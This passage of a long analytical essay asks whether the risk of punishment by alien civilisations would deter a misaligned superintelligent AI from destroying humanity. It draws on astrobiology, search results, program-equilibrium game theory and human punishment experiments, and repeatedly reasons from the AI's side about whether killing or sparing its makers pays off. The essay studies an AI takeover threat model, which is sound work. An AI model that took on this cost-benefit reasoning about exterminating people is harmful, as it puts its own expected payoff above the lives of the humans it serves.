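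On these assumptions, about one galaxy in a million produces an expansionist civilisation. Together, these civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If humanity's descendants also expand, they should meet the first of these civilisations in 200 million to two billion years.

Quiet civilisations, which stay small or die young, could be much more numerous than expansionist ones, but the model gives little reason to expect any nearby. If each lasts a million years, there would have to be more than ten million of them for every expansionist one for even one other to be active in our galaxy now.

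### Is our date really evidence?

The deadline explanation treats humanity as a random draw from all the civilisations that will ever exist, which makes humanity's early arrival look suspicious. Someone who rejects that assumption may see nothing to explain. In a large enough universe, a few civilisations will arise early whatever happens later, and their members will find themselves living at an early date.

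Using our date to set the rate is also odd, because humanity has not become expansionist and may never do so. Hanson and colleagues reply with an analogy. A visitor to a strange planet who judges that she could jump 1.3 metres there has learned something about its gravity even if she never jumps. The reply works if humanity is in roughly the position from which expansionist civilisations start. If they usually start under quite different conditions, our date is weak evidence of theirs.

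The self-indication assumption treats your own existence as evidence for hypotheses under which more observers are in your position. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that it favours a higher ratio of quiet civilisations to expansionist ones, in direct proportion to the ratio. It would also count against Sandberg and colleagues' high chances of being alone, since a universe where life starts easily has more observers. An AI's estimate could therefore depend heavily on how it reasons from its own existence, and philosophers have not settled how to do this.

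Another, more ordinary explanation for the early date might be that small stars are bad places for life. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) notes that if hard steps are real, we would be unlikely to find ourselves around a yellow star like the Sun, unless planets that always keep one face towards their star are uninhabitable. Many planets of small stars would be like this. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life must follow a path like Earth's, and that ocean worlds, for example, might avoid most of the difficulties. The puzzle would disappear only if small stars were almost entirely unsuitable for life.

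### Were there any hard steps?

Mills and colleagues question the reasoning behind the model. Carter noticed that humans took about half the Sun's lifetime to appear. If intelligence normally evolved much faster than that, he could see no reason why it had taken so long here. He thought it unlikely that the time intelligence normally takes to evolve matched the Sun's lifetime by coincidence, so he concluded that it normally takes far longer and that Earth was lucky.

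Mills and colleagues suggest that humans took so long to evolve because conditions on Earth could not support them earlier. People need at least 53% to 59% as much oxygen as the air contains now, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only the last 9% of the planet's history. An open fire needs about 88% of today's level. If each stage of evolution became possible only after the oceans and atmosphere changed, but then followed fairly quickly, humans would appear late even if no step was improbable.

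They also dispute the main evidence that particular steps were hard, which is that each seems to have happened only once. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving a trace. Or the first lineage to succeed may have crowded out later ones or destroyed the conditions that made the step possible, as oxygen-producing microbes destroyed the conditions for the chemistry that began life. Biologists long believed that complex cells had only once turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ for photosynthesis, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know they had existed.

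This is a serious alternative to the hard-steps model, but Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted that model. The five steps researchers most often propose are about 840 million years apart on average, and their spacing is fairly even, as the model predicts. The rise of oxygen might have been lucky, in which case the hard steps would be geological. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) also describes their account as an alternative to the lists of hard steps.

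If they are right, extra time gives long-lived planets much less of an advantage, the date of our appearance is less surprising, and Hanson and colleagues have much less reason to think that the universe is filling up. But technological species should then be more common, which makes it harder to explain why we see none. If there are many civilisations and no visible expansion, something almost always stops them from spreading. An AI might then have many neighbours, but few that could reach far enough to punish it.

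### What searches have found

A civilisation that uses a great deal of energy must release it as heat, whether or not it wants to be found, so astronomers look for unexplained infrared light. Sandberg and colleagues cite a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight, and only a few that were consistent with more than 50%. A civilisation that used a tenth of its galaxy's light could have escaped notice. The survey also shows distant galaxies as they were when the light left them, so it cannot rule out civilisations that began expanding later.

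Astronomers also search for Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures around a star that collect its light. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) started with about five million stars within 1,000 light-years. About 320,000 had usable measurements at the right infrared wavelengths, and about 11,000 of those resembled the team's models of a star with a partial Dyson sphere. Removing dusty young stars, blurred images and other false alarms left seven candidates, all small red stars with more infrared light than anyone could easily explain.

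Galaxies behind the stars explain at least two of the candidates. Other astronomers had already found radio emission close to several of them, which is rare for such stars but common for active galaxies. They had also found that in most cases the infrared light came from a slightly different position than the visible light. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in a later *Project Hephaistos* paper, used the James Webb Space Telescope to examine two candidates that had no radio emission. Each had a distant galaxy almost directly behind it that was producing the extra infrared, and the earlier telescope could not separate the galaxy from the star. The paper does not settle the other five cases, but they are no longer good evidence for aliens.

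The lack of good candidates limits how common large structures can be. An earlier study by the Suazo group, covering more than 100 million stars, found that in the best-constrained case at most about one star in 100,000 has a partial Dyson sphere, and possibly none do. The 2024 search considered only structures that capture at least a tenth of a star's light, so smaller ones could be common but undetected.

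Radio silence is even weaker evidence. Spahn and Teufl model planets that switch at random between having no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a space age in which they send and receive signals. They assume that signals can be detected over at most a few hundred light-years and that humans have been listening for 65 years. At the density of stars they use, there are about 460,000 stars within 300 light-years of us, or roughly one in 650,000 of the Milky Way's stars. Even if habitable planets are common, the median chance that we would have heard from anyone by now was below 42% across a wide range of assumptions. It was below 6% if life elsewhere usually takes as long to develop as it did on Earth.

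### Quiet, distant or late

Together, the searches make it unlikely that there are easily detectable civilisations nearby. If an expansionist civilisation had arisen in the Milky Way more than a few tens of millions of years ago, it would probably have reached the Sun by now. Small, young or hidden civilisations could still exist, as could expansionist ones that are too far away to see or have not yet started expanding.

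*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) adds the possibility of machines that spread widely without visibly changing the places they reach. Such machines, if hidden in the solar system, would be well placed to observe an AI's conduct. Nobody has found any sign of them, but some scientists have proposed checking images of the Moon for alien artefacts.

If the galaxy is crowded, hiding is not a very good explanation for why we see no one. Sandberg and colleagues point out that any such explanation must apply to almost every civilisation. If there were thousands of civilisations and 99% of them hid, the rest could still be visible. Naudé discusses the "dark forest" hypothesis, on which every civilisation keeps quiet for fear that a stronger one will destroy it. But a civilisation that attacks whoever reveals itself would attack the AI whether or not it had spared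 humans, so the threat of attack gives the AI no reason to spare them.

### Who is close enough to meet

The Milky Way is the first place to look for a civilisation that might punish the AI, because the AI would encounter any civilisation there comparatively soon, but the evidence is also most discouraging there. Any other civilisation in the galaxy must be quiet unless it started very recently, and one that has never left its own planetary system may be no match for a superintelligence.

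Ord estimates that the AI could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies. The chance that this region contains no other civilisation should lie between Sandberg and colleagues' figures for our galaxy and for the observable universe. In a reply quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Ord thinks it more likely than not that we are alone there, but considers the alternative quite plausible. Two expanding civilisations can meet halfway even if neither could reach the other's home. The AI might therefore encounter civilisations that began up to twice as far away as it could travel, which makes the volume to consider eight times larger.

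If Hanson and colleagues are right, meetings between civilisations are close to certain. Territories of the size they predict would divide 20 billion galaxies among 700 to 200,000 civilisations. An AI that gave their model a 20% chance of being correct, and otherwise expected to be alone, would put its chance of meeting another civilisation at about 20%, twice the figure that the defender of deterrence used in the earlier estimate. But the meeting would be hundreds of millions of years away, too late to deter an impatient AI.

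The AI would also lose more by delaying if it had neighbours. Suppose that it would meet rivals on every side after a billion years. If it starts a year late, each border will be half a year's travel closer to home, and the AI will lose about 1.5 billionths of its territory. That is seven or eight times the proportion it would lose by waiting a year in an empty universe, but it is still very small compared with a 20% chance of meeting someone who might object.

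The observable universe includes galaxies so distant that the AI could never reach them or meet anyone from them. We see these galaxies as they were billions of years ago. However many civilisations they contain, none could punish the AI directly. Those civilisations could matter only if the AI's choice was evidence about their own choices, or if they ran simulations of AIs like it.

### If the universe is infinite

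Astronomers do not know whether space is infinite. If it is, and if conditions are broadly similar everywhere, then anything with some fixed chance of happening in a region of a given size will happen infinitely many times. There would be infinitely many civilisations even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ regions the size of the observable universe contained any. The first premise of the deterrence argument, that other civilisations exist, would then be true beyond reasonable doubt.

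An infinite universe would make no difference to punishment by contact, because the AI could still reach only a finite region, and its chance of meeting anyone would still depend on how common civilisations are there. Civilisations beyond that region matter only for responses that do not require contact. An infinite universe would contain infinitely many civilisations that punish the exploitation of the weak, but also infinitely many that punish mercy or reward cruelty, provided that such civilisations are possible at all. Counting them therefore cannot show how the AI should act, and the argument has to rest on the proportion of each kind.

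A share of an infinite collection depends on the order in which you count. Suppose that every large region contains three civilisations that punish exploitation for each one that punishes mercy. Counting region by region, the first kind makes up 75% of the total. But both groups are infinite, so you could also pair every member of one with a member of the other, with nobody left over, by looking further and further away for partners from the rarer group. The same is true of whole numbers. In their usual order, half are even, but if you list them as two odd numbers followed by one even number, and continue for ever, every number still appears and only about a third of any long stretch is even.

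The natural solution is to draw a sphere around Earth, calculate the share inside it, and find the value it approaches as the sphere grows. If the universe is much the same everywhere, the result will not depend on where the sphere is centred. This method may be good enough for a universe that is simply very large and uniform.

The share of civilisations that protect the weak depends on how you count them if new regions of space keep forming at an increasing rate, as they do in some theories of the early universe. Suppose every civilisation lasts for two ages, exploiting the weak in the first and protecting them in the second, and ten times as many civilisations are born in each age as in the one before. At any time there are ten young civilisations for every old one, so about 9% of civilisations are protectors. But if you follow each civilisation through its whole life, it is a protector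 for half of that time. Both methods describe the same universe correctly, and no observation would show which of them the AI should use.

The AI would also have to decide how much weight to give each civilisation. It might weigh them by their resources, since a civilisation with ten million galaxies could reward or punish far more than one with a single planet. It might instead give most weight to those whose decisions are most closely linked to its own. Each choice could produce a different balance between P, the chance of punishment for killing humans, and Q, the chance of punishment for sparing them. If the AI had no reason to prefer one choice, it would not know whether the infinite part of the universe gave it more reason to kill humans or to spare them.

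## When it pays to punish those who exploit cooperators

Any estimate of how many civilisations would punish exploitation has to come from theory or from the minds found on Earth. Game theorists and biologists have developed the theory by studying when agents that protect the weak can compete successfully with agents that do not.

### Programs that read each other's code

When players submit programs that read each other's code, a program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, where no player could gain by switching to a different one. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld told Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that the earliest papers on the subject all found the same example, a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everyone else. If both players submit it, they get 2 points each, and a player who switches to any other program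 gets at most 1. But even an extra space in one of the programs makes both defect.

FairBot is less fragile because it relies on proofs about what its opponent will do. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other. Barasz and colleagues show this using Löb's theorem. Under the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. A proof that both FairBots cooperate would cause both to cooperate, so by the theorem such a proof exists, and both programs find it.

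PrudentBot can exploit CooperateBot because it also checks how its opponent would act towards a third party, DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues show that a program of this type cannot both cooperate with FairBot and exploit CooperateBot if it checks only how its opponent acts towards it. Both opponents respond to cooperation with cooperation, so the program cannot distinguish between them.

A protector can also base its decision on how its opponent treats third parties. JustBot cooperates with any program that it can prove would cooperate with FairBot. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, so it passes this test however many CooperateBots it exploits. JustBot's name is misleading, and a commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* wrongly assumed that it tested how its opponents treat CooperateBot.

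A program that really protected CooperateBot would cooperate only with those that cooperate with CooperateBot. Call it GuardBot.

### How many guards are enough

Suppose an agent will play one game against each of k CooperateBots and g GuardBots. If it cooperates with all of them, it gets 2k + 2g points. If it exploits the CooperateBots, it gets 3 points from each of them, but the GuardBots defect, so it can get only 1 point from each of those. Its total is 3k + g, and exploitation pays if

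3k + g > 2k + 2g, or k > g

Exploiting CooperateBots earns more points than cooperating with them if they outnumber GuardBots. With 60 CooperateBots and 40 GuardBots, an exploiter gets 220 points and a cooperator gets 200. With the numbers reversed, the exploiter gets only 180.

Fewer guards are needed if they punish exploiters as well as refusing to cooperate with them. If each guard takes F points from an exploiter, exploitation is worthwhile only if k, the number of CooperateBots, is greater than (1 + F) × g, where g is the number of guards. One guard can therefore protect nine CooperateBots with a penalty of 8 points, or 99 with a penalty of 98.

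In this example, an agent gains as much by exploiting a CooperateBot as it loses when a guard refuses to cooperate. Destroying Earth might add only a billionth to an AI's resources, so a much smaller proportion of guards could deter it. However, the example also assumes that the agent is sure to meet the guards. The AI already has humans within reach and may never meet anyone who would defend them.

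A serious flaw in GuardBot is that it does not check how its opponent will treat GuardBot itself. A program that cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against everyone else passes the test and gets 3 points from each guard, while the guard gets 0. This always scores higher than cooperating with both, and it scores higher than exploiting the CooperateBots if there are more than half as many guards as CooperateBots. The CooperateBots remain safe for a time, but guards that score this badly are unlikely to last.

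One of the 21 programs in an online tournament behaved this way, cooperating with the three programs that always cooperated and defecting against all the others. It finished well behind the winner. But many of the programs moved at random, and when a reader reran the tournament 100 times to reduce the effect of luck, it had the highest average score. Another entrant had announced that he was submitting a GuardBot, but his program did the reverse and defected against anyone who would cooperate with CooperateBot. It is easy to claim to protect the weak, so an AI would also have reason to doubt a civilisation that made this claim.

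The simplest repair is for GuardBot to cooperate only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and GuardBot. Another is to have guards of many ranks. The lowest rank checks how an opponent treats CooperateBot, the next checks how it treats the lowest rank, and so on. Anyone who exploits a guard then loses the cooperation of the rank above. An agent that cannot tell which rank it is facing risks more by defecting than it can expect to gain.

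### What a guard gives up

A repaired GuardBot still scores lower than FairBot because it protects others. It refuses to cooperate with PrudentBot, an exploiter, and so gets 1 point where FairBot gets 2. The two score the same against CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and other guards. A player who cared only about points would therefore submit FairBot and leave others to protect CooperateBots.

In the online discussion *My solution, which assumes computation is expensive*, the proposer of the guard's rule thought that defecting against anyone who defects against CooperateBot would let decent agents find each other with little computation, since it takes only one prediction about the opponent. He expected few opponents to cooperate with CooperateBot and then defect against him. A critic replied that the rule would mean defecting against agents that follow updateless decision theory, because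 they exploit CooperateBot too. If the critic is right, the rule would keep the guard from cooperating with some of the most capable agents it could meet.

A guard might still avoid exploiters out of prudence, since they would probably exploit it like CooperateBot if it ever became unable to retaliate. This risk matters much less to a civilisation that is confident of staying strong.

Barasz and colleagues doubt that agents like JustBot would arise naturally. They compare it with TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot. A program can reward or punish others for anything, and the logic gives no more reason to punish programs that exploit CooperateBot than to punish those that cooperate with it.

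They also point out that almost anything can be described as a CooperateBot. A cold virus could in principle mutate and put you in hospital, so its staying mild can be described as cooperation. Nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends. A guard that protected every CooperateBot would have to punish people for staying at home with a cold, so it needs some way to decide which CooperateBots matter. Barasz and colleagues say they might negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly. If humans cannot respond to a superintelligence in any way that matters, a distant civilisation would have to care about them for some other reason, such as their ability to suffer or to make plans.

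### How unconditional cooperators let defectors back in

A population can also lose its protection against defectors because all its members cooperate. If every program is a FairBot, a CooperateBot does just as well without checking its opponent's code, so CooperateBots spread if checking takes any effort. Once there are enough of them, DefectBots can survive by exploiting them.

One analysis posted online uses the same payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, but deducts a small amount from FairBot's score for its reasoning and twice as much from PrudentBot's. If FairBot loses 0.02 points, a population of 97% FairBots, 2% CooperateBots and 1% PrudentBots is in equilibrium. All three average 1.98 points, and no other program of this type would do better. PrudentBots make up for their larger deduction by exploiting CooperateBots, which lose as much from this on average as they save by not checking other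 programs.

In simulations, the population cycled rather than settling at these proportions. FairBots were a large majority most of the time. CooperateBots gradually became more common, PrudentBots multiplied by exploiting them, and FairBots then took over again. DefectBots remained rare.

This is a problem for the deterrence argument because the exploiters help sustain cooperation. PrudentBots exploit naive cooperators and so keep them from becoming numerous enough to support DefectBots. A GuardBot would do slightly worse than a FairBot in this population because it would lose the PrudentBots' cooperation. This shows that cooperation among the strong can survive without anyone protecting the weak, though it does not show that advanced civilisations exploit the weak.

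### Reputation and the leading eight

Biologists study indirect reciprocity in animals and people. Under indirect reciprocity, individuals help those with a reputation for helping others. According to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, no two individuals have to meet more than once, but everyone must continually assess what the others do.

In the usual model, two members of a large population meet at random, and one of them, the donor, can give up an amount c to give the other a larger benefit b. Each member has a good or bad reputation. A social norm combines a rule for when donors should help with a rule for how observers judge them afterwards. Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006), in *The leading eight*, considered all 4,096 combinations of 16 rules for acting and 256 rules for judging. They found eight norms that produce almost complete cooperation and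 that no rare alternative strategy can invade.

Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, describe what these norms have in common:

- Members in good standing help each other and keep their good name by doing so.
- Anyone who refuses to help a member in good standing gets a bad name.
- A member in good standing can refuse to help a bad one without losing their good name.
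- A bad member can recover by helping a good one.

The rule against defecting on members in good standing is close to what deterrence requires. It protects even victims who are too weak to retaliate, because the whole population punishes the defector. If distant civilisations shared any of these norms and regarded humans as members in good standing, an AI that exploited humans would lose its good reputation with all of them.

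The norms disagree about three other judgements, as *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) explains. One is whether a good member who helps a bad one stays good. The other two are whether a bad member becomes good by helping another bad member, and whether it becomes good by refusing to help one. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight combinations.

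Unconditional cooperators help everybody, so it matters a great deal to them whether helping a bad member counts as wrong. Four of the eight norms condemn such help. The best known of these is stern judging. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) found that it emerged by natural selection in a model where groups competed as well as individuals. The table compares stern judging with three other simple norms, using the definitions in *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*. All four norms in the table approve of helping a good member and condemn refusing to.

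| Norm | Helping a bad member | Refusing to help a bad member |
|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |
| Scoring | Good | Bad |

According to *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, stern judging supports the most cooperation of the four norms, followed closely by simple standing. Shunning and scoring generally cannot keep cooperation above 50%. Both penalise people for refusing to help those who deserve no help, so a good member who meets a bad one either loses their good reputation or rewards a defector.

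*Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) points out that stern judging never leaves more than one correct action. A donor must help good members and refuse bad ones. If one in ten members is in bad standing, an unconditional cooperator will help a bad member about one time in ten when it is the donor, and will then be in bad standing itself until it next helps a good member. During that time, others are supposed to refuse to help it, so an AI that exploited it would improve its own reputation.

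Under simple standing, an unconditional cooperator never loses its protection in this way. The theory supports both norms, so it does not settle whether a population of good reciprocators would defend an unconditional cooperator.

Humans might also have a bad reputation because they farm and kill animals that cannot retaliate. A distant civilisation that applied the norm consistently could regard an AI's attack on humans as justified punishment. It might even count humans' building and empowering the AI as helping a bad member.

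### How reliable reputations must be

Glynatsi and colleagues give the exact conditions under which a norm is stable when observers make mistakes. A donor compares the cost of helping with the improvement in reputation it brings. Under stern judging, a good name is worth one extra benefit, b. If each judgement has a chance m of coming out the wrong way round, the condition is

(1 − 2m) × b > c

If the recipient of help gains three times what the helper gives up, the norm survives as long as fewer than a third of judgements are wrong. That is a surprisingly high tolerance for error, but in the model everyone hears the same verdict, even when it is mistaken, and goes on to play many more games.

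If observers form separate opinions, mistakes can spread. Suppose you think Anna is good, I think she is bad, and Ben refuses to help her. Under stern judging, you now think badly of Ben and I think well of him. We will then disagree about how to judge whoever deals with Ben next.

The formula also assumes that a donor is certain to find its good name useful later. As a rough adjustment, let q be the chance that the donor later needs help from someone who has heard about its conduct. The condition becomes q × (1 − 2m) × b > c. If b is three times c and one judgement in ten is wrong, q must be above about 42%. An AI gives up so little by sparing humans that a far smaller q could be enough, as long as other civilisations had something valuable to offer or withhold.

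### Who pays for punishment?

A donor who refuses to help saves c in this model, so norms of refusing to help defectors are much easier to sustain than a norm that requires members to use their own resources to harm them. *Indirect reciprocity provides a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2009) added such punishment and found it efficient only in a narrow range of conditions. Theory therefore gives more reason to expect reciprocators than punishers. But a civilisation that refuses to trade with another also gives up its own share of the gains.

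When punishers lose something by punishing, those who cooperate but never punish have an advantage. They benefit from the good behaviour that punishers enforce without helping to enforce it. Biologists call them second-order free riders. As they replace the punishers, defecting becomes safe again. A civilisation that traded with an AI that had killed its makers would be a second-order free rider, and it might not think it had done anything wrong.

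The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this problem in a 1986 computer model. Each of 20 players could defect, which raised that player's score by 3 points and lowered every other player's by 1. Anyone who saw the defection could give up 2 points to lower the defector's score by 9. Players who scored well had more offspring. Because punishing lowered the punisher's own score, the willingness to punish tended to decline, and defection then became common.

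Axelrod then added a metanorm, a rule that players should also punish anyone who sees a defection and lets it pass. Each punishment still took 2 points from the punisher and 9 from the player punished, so punishing a defection was worthwhile if the chance of being caught and punished for ignoring it was above 2 in 9, or about 22%. Cooperation held in all five of his runs. However, this works only if enough players are willing to punish at the start, and when José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo reran the model for much longer in 2005, the norm usually collapsed eventually.

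Enforcing a metanorm requires better information than enforcing a norm. An observer must know that someone defected, that a third party knew about it, and that the third party did nothing. Planet-scale exploitation might leave traces, but it is hard to see what trace a decision not to punish it would leave.

Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson proposed a different solution in 2003. In their model, people live in many groups that sometimes come into conflict, and a group with more cooperators is more likely to win and replace its rival. This competition does not easily preserve ordinary cooperation in large groups, because cooperators always give up points that defectors keep. Punishers lose points only when somebody defects, so their disadvantage almost disappears once defectors are rare. If a punisher loses 2 points for each defector punished and only one encounter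 in a hundred involves a defection, the average loss is 0.02 points per encounter, which is small enough for occasional victories over less cooperative groups to offset.

Competition between groups may not be essential. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* examines it together with a second possible route, in which individuals can choose not to take part. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) argue in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* that modest punishment can produce a great deal of cooperation by itself.

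But competition between groups may also favour useful norms over useless ones, which punishment cannot do. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* notes that punishment can stabilise any behaviour, including food taboos and harmful customs. It could therefore stabilise a norm of exploiting the weak. Groups with better norms may win wars, but they may also attract more migrants or imitators.

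### A simulation with unequal power

Most of these models give every player the same strength, so they leave out the main feature of humanity's position, which is that it would be weaker than the AI. One amateur simulation posted online includes differences in strength. Players who accumulate points become more powerful, and those who run out die. "Opportunists" attack anyone weaker than themselves but deal fairly with everyone else, much as a misaligned AI might. "Avengers" never attack first, but they retaliate permanently against anyone who does, even if the victim was another player.

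With 50 of each, about half of the Avengers survived on average, and none of the Opportunists did. Without Avengers, a single Opportunist sometimes outlasted everyone. A milder strategy, which began by retaliating once against known aggressors and then copied its opponent's last move, did not guarantee that the peaceful players won.

In another version of the model, players formed alliances and half of all first attacks were blamed on the victim. The peaceful players still usually won, because Opportunists kept attacking and were eventually caught. This is encouraging, but the author calls it a toy model. At least a third of the players were peaceful from the start, and the game ran for up to 200 rounds. An AI that attacks only once, before it has met any other civilisation, gives the others no second chance to catch it.

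### Civilisations that meet once, or never

The most familiar reason to cooperate is that two players may meet again. Cooperation can evolve this way only if the chance of another meeting is greater than c/b. Expansionist civilisations might satisfy this condition, since two that meet at a border could remain neighbours for billions of years. That gives them a reason to treat each other well, but no reason to quarrel over what one of them did to a third party that is already dead. If anything, it gives them more to lose by starting a quarrel.

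A civilisation that punished the AI would also get little benefit from deterring others. In a village, people who hear about a punishment behave better towards the punisher the next week. News of an interstellar punishment travels no faster than light, and most AIs it might deter will have decided whether to turn on their own makers long before it arrives. Punishment is worthwhile for its effects only if the punisher expects to meet someone else who will treat it differently after hearing about the punishment.

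A civilisation that needs nothing from the AI can punish it by refusing to deal with it and lose little by doing so, and a civilisation much stronger than the AI could use force without much risk. If the two are equals, force could lose both sides a large part of what they have, and a civilisation is then most tempted to leave the punishment to someone else.

Shared reputation is harder to arrange. The models rely on a public verdict that reaches everyone before their next meeting. The AI would be the only surviving witness to what happened on Earth, and two civilisations that heard different accounts could disagree about who deserved punishment.

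Perhaps the most basic difficulty is that the evolutionary models need many generations for good norms to replace bad ones. If first meetings are as far off as Hanson and colleagues estimate, the civilisations involved might have had few earlier encounters, leaving interstellar evolution almost no time to produce a norm. We therefore cannot use the models to estimate what proportion of civilisations would punish exploitation at a first meeting.

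Between civilisations that never meet, refusal and force are impossible, and reputation has no effect. Only the results about programs could still apply, because they depend on predicting what another agent will do. Barasz and colleagues regard their model's perfectly reliable exchange of code as artificial even for programs that do meet.

The members of a civilisation, by contrast, may have lived in groups for thousands of generations, where they met repeatedly, gossiped about each other and could punish with little effort or risk. They could easily have evolved a disposition to punish those who exploit the weak. If that disposition survived the transition to advanced technology and extended to strangers of another species, the civilisation might bring it to its first meeting with an AI.

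## What humans, animals and AI systems show about punishing minds

Humans are the only known species with advanced technology, so they are the most direct evidence of how such a species treats those who exploit the weak. Deterrence depends mainly on third-party punishment, meaning punishment by bystanders who were not harmed, because an AI that killed everyone on Earth would leave no victims to retaliate.

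### Paying to punish a stranger

In *Third-party punishment and social norms*, Fehr and Fischbacher (2004) studied whether students in Zurich would give up money to punish one stranger for treating another badly. In one experiment, 66 students played in anonymous groups of three. Player A had 100 points and could give up to 50 of them to player B, who had none and no say in the amount. Player C had 50 points, and for each one that C spent on punishment, A lost three. The points were worth real money and everyone played only once, so a purely selfish C would never punish.

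For each possible gift below 50, about 60% of the 22 people in C's position chose to punish, and they punished smaller gifts more heavily. An A who gave nothing lost 42 points on average and kept 58, slightly more than the 50 left by an equal split.

Another experiment added a bystander who could punish the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each had 10 points, which they could keep (defect) or give to the other player (cooperate), and the experimenters tripled any points given. Two cooperators ended up with 30 points each, while a player who exploited a cooperator got 40. Of the 24 bystanders, 11 punished a player who had exploited a cooperator. Only five punished when both players had defected, and they punished much more lightly. The bystanders therefore objected mainly to exploitation rather than defection in general, which is encouraging for the deterrence argument.

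A further experiment with 94 people compared bystanders with victims.

| Who could punish the defector | Share who did | Average loss to the defector |
|---|---|---|
| The victim, or the other defector | 67% | 25 points |
| A bystander, when the defector had exploited a cooperator | 59% | 9 points |

Defecting gained a player 10 points. The player lost more than that if the other player could retaliate, but slightly less, about 9 points, if only one bystander could punish. Two such bystanders would have taken about 18 points, making defection a bad choice again. Carpenter and Matthews also found in *Norm Enforcement* that bystanders punish less than victims do, and they note that Fehr and Fischbacher's results might have been different with more than one bystander.

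*The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* reports the same gap between victims and bystanders. It also tested hidden punishment, which the culprit would never find out about. Bystanders used this less than open punishment, but still punished unfair players more than fair ones. Some people evidently want retribution for its own sake. A distant civilisation might have to want it for its own sake too, since interstellar punishment would deter few others.

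### How much humans differ

Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran similar games with 1,762 adults from 15 populations, including foragers, herders and small farmers, for *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006). In every population, people became more willing to punish as the division became more unequal. But the rate of punishment varied greatly between populations. When player A gave nothing, about 28% of Tsimane bystanders in Bolivia punished, compared with more than 90% of Gusii bystanders in Kenya. Populations that punished more also tended to be more generous.

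These groups belong to one species and have very similar genes, so culture alone can probably change the rate of punishment by a factor of three. A civilisation's attitude to punishment might change just as much during the millions of years before it meets anyone.

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter found that some people punish those who cooperate. They studied 1,120 people in 16 groups from cities around the world. Playing in fours, people decided how much to put into a common pot that benefited all four players, and could then pay to punish each other. In Boston and Melbourne, players mostly punished those who had contributed little. In some other cities, including Muscat and Athens, players also spent heavily on punishing people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Such punishment was more common where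 the rule of law was weak, and it held cooperation down.

An AI might take this as evidence that Q, the chance of punishment for sparing humans, is above zero. But the players who punished cooperators were in the same group as them, and some may have been taking revenge for being punished in an earlier round. A distant civilisation would have no such grudge against an AI that had been kind to its makers.

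### Do people punish outside the laboratory?

The philosopher Francesco Guala doubts that these experiments describe ordinary life. In *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012), he reviewed studies of small societies and found little evidence that individuals maintain cooperation by making sacrifices to punish others. People instead gossip about offenders, mock them, avoid them, or act together so that nobody bears much of the burden. If civilisations behave this way, an AI should expect far more reciprocators than punishers.

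Eric Pedersen, Robert Kurzban and Michael McCullough suspect that the design of the experiments encourages punishment. Fehr and Fischbacher asked bystanders to state in advance how they would respond to each possible choice, which may prompt them to treat the choices differently. In *Do Humans Really Punish Altruistically?* (2013), Pedersen and his co-authors removed this and other features that might produce misleading results. Victims still punished unfair treatment, but bystanders hardly did. Fehr and Fischbacher had cited earlier studies in which asking for decisions in advance made no difference.

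Even among humans, estimates of the share of bystanders who punish therefore range from almost none to more than 90%. These estimates all concern people who harmed other people for small sums of money. Nobody has tested how humans would respond if one alien species destroyed another, though the much greater harm might provoke a stronger response.

Punishing may have some innate basis. *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants* (Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2022) used eye tracking to let eight-month-olds control what happened to characters on a screen. If an infant stared at a character, a stone fell and crushed it. In five experiments with a total of 120 infants, the infants looked more at characters that had behaved badly towards others. Children this young have had little moral teaching, but staring requires no sacrifice, so the result does not show that people are born willing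 to make sacrifices to punish others.

### Retaliation among animals

Chimpanzees are among our closest living relatives, so their behaviour gives some evidence of how old third-party punishment is. In *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees*, Riedl, Jensen and colleagues (2012) gave chimpanzees a way to stop a thief from eating stolen food. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Crime, punishment and chimpanzees* (2012), the 13 animals would open a trapdoor when a thief took their grapes and pellets, but showed no interest in doing so when it robbed another chimpanzee. Riedl and colleagues suggest that third-party punishment may have evolved only after the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

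We can't tell from thirteen captive animals what the whole species does. *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees* (2012) describes bystanders breaking up fights. They rarely did so, and in one group only the two highest-ranking males intervened. Interventions were more common when the group was unstable, which suggests that they mainly served to keep the peace. *Third-party punishment-like behavior in a rat model* describes a possible parallel in rats, but as its title indicates, the resemblance to human punishment is uncertain.

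Retaliation by victims is much more widespread. Cleaner fish eat parasites from the skin of larger "client" fish, but they sometimes eat the client's mucus instead. *Human and nonhuman norms* notes that clients punish cleaners for this.

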